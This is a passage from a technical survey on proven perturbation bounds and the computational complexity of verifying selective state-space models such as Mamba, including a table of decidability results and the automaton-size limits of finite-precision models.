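The proof is by induction. At each step, the new gap is at most a_t times the old gap plus (1 − a_t) times E, so a gap of at most E stays at most E. For M = 1, ρ = 0.1 and η = 0, the bound is about 0.21. Humphries and Midgley construct runs whose gap comes arbitrarily close to 0.10, so for small changes no bound based only on M, ρ and η could be much less than half as large. An earlier method, which measures the change in the timescale by subtraction, gives a bound that grows with sequence length unless the timescale has a positive lower limit.

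The bound probably becomes very loose when it is extended from one number to a whole block. The test used two small models trained on a day of stock-market orders, and combined worst-case bounds for every stage of each block. For one block, a change of δ in the normalised input is proven to move the output by at most 9.3 million times δ. Across the blocks, the proven bounds were between about 306,000 and 3.2 million times the largest effect that gradient attacks could find. Those attacks may miss the worst case, but probably not by that much.

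Following the perturbation around one given input sequence gives a far tighter bound than the bound that covers every input at every length. For small perturbations, this local bound was at most 12.7 times the effect that the attacks found, but it covers only the neighbourhood of that sequence.

The theorem also assumes a more exact update formula than the one in Mamba's released code, and for the released version it requires an upper limit on the timescale. A bound for each block does not by itself guarantee a bound for the complete model. *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating* (2025) reports a similar gap in its experiments, where better stability measures for the Mamba core did not reduce the full network's error under perturbation.

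### How hard exact verification is

Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, study how hard it is to decide whether any input sequence makes a model give a particular answer. The table shows the difficulty under different restrictions. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the running time is exponential.

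| Restriction | Gated models such as Mamba | Models with fixed matrices |
|---|---|---|
| None | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Length limit that counts in full towards the problem's size | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Length limit written in binary | At least PSPACE-hard, within NEXP | At least NP-hard, within NEXP |
| Constant number of bits per value | PSPACE-complete (for six bits or more) | Within PSPACE |

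The undecidability proof uses a model that checks the steps of a computer program. The input sequence lists the steps, the hidden state keeps two counters, and small ReLU networks between the layers test whether each step is valid. The model accepts some sequence if and only if the program halts. The recurrence is linear with fixed matrices, so the ReLU networks are enough to make verification undecidable. Thapliyal's classifier avoids this difficulty because it has no ReLU networks between its layers.

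On real hardware, each value has a fixed number of bits, so checking sequences up to some finite length can show whether a sequence of any length makes the model accept. Alsmann and Lange prove that if a model with L layers, d values per layer and b bits per value accepts any sequence, it also accepts a sequence of at most 2^(2Ldb) symbols. In a longer sequence, the complete hidden state must repeat, and removing the symbols between the two occurrences doesn't change the answer. But for two layers of 16 values with eight bits each, that limit is 2^512 symbols, or about 10^154.

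Like a direct method, the algorithm for this case never builds an unrolled network. It generates a sequence one symbol at a time and stores only the current hidden state and a step counter. This keeps memory use small, but every known algorithm still takes exponential time in the worst case.

*On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (2026) also cites the result that state-space models with fixed precision can recognise only regular languages, the languages that finite automata recognise. So there is always an automaton that matches such a model exactly, and L* would find it if it had exact answers to its equivalence queries. For the two-layer example, though, the automaton could have as many as 2^256 states.
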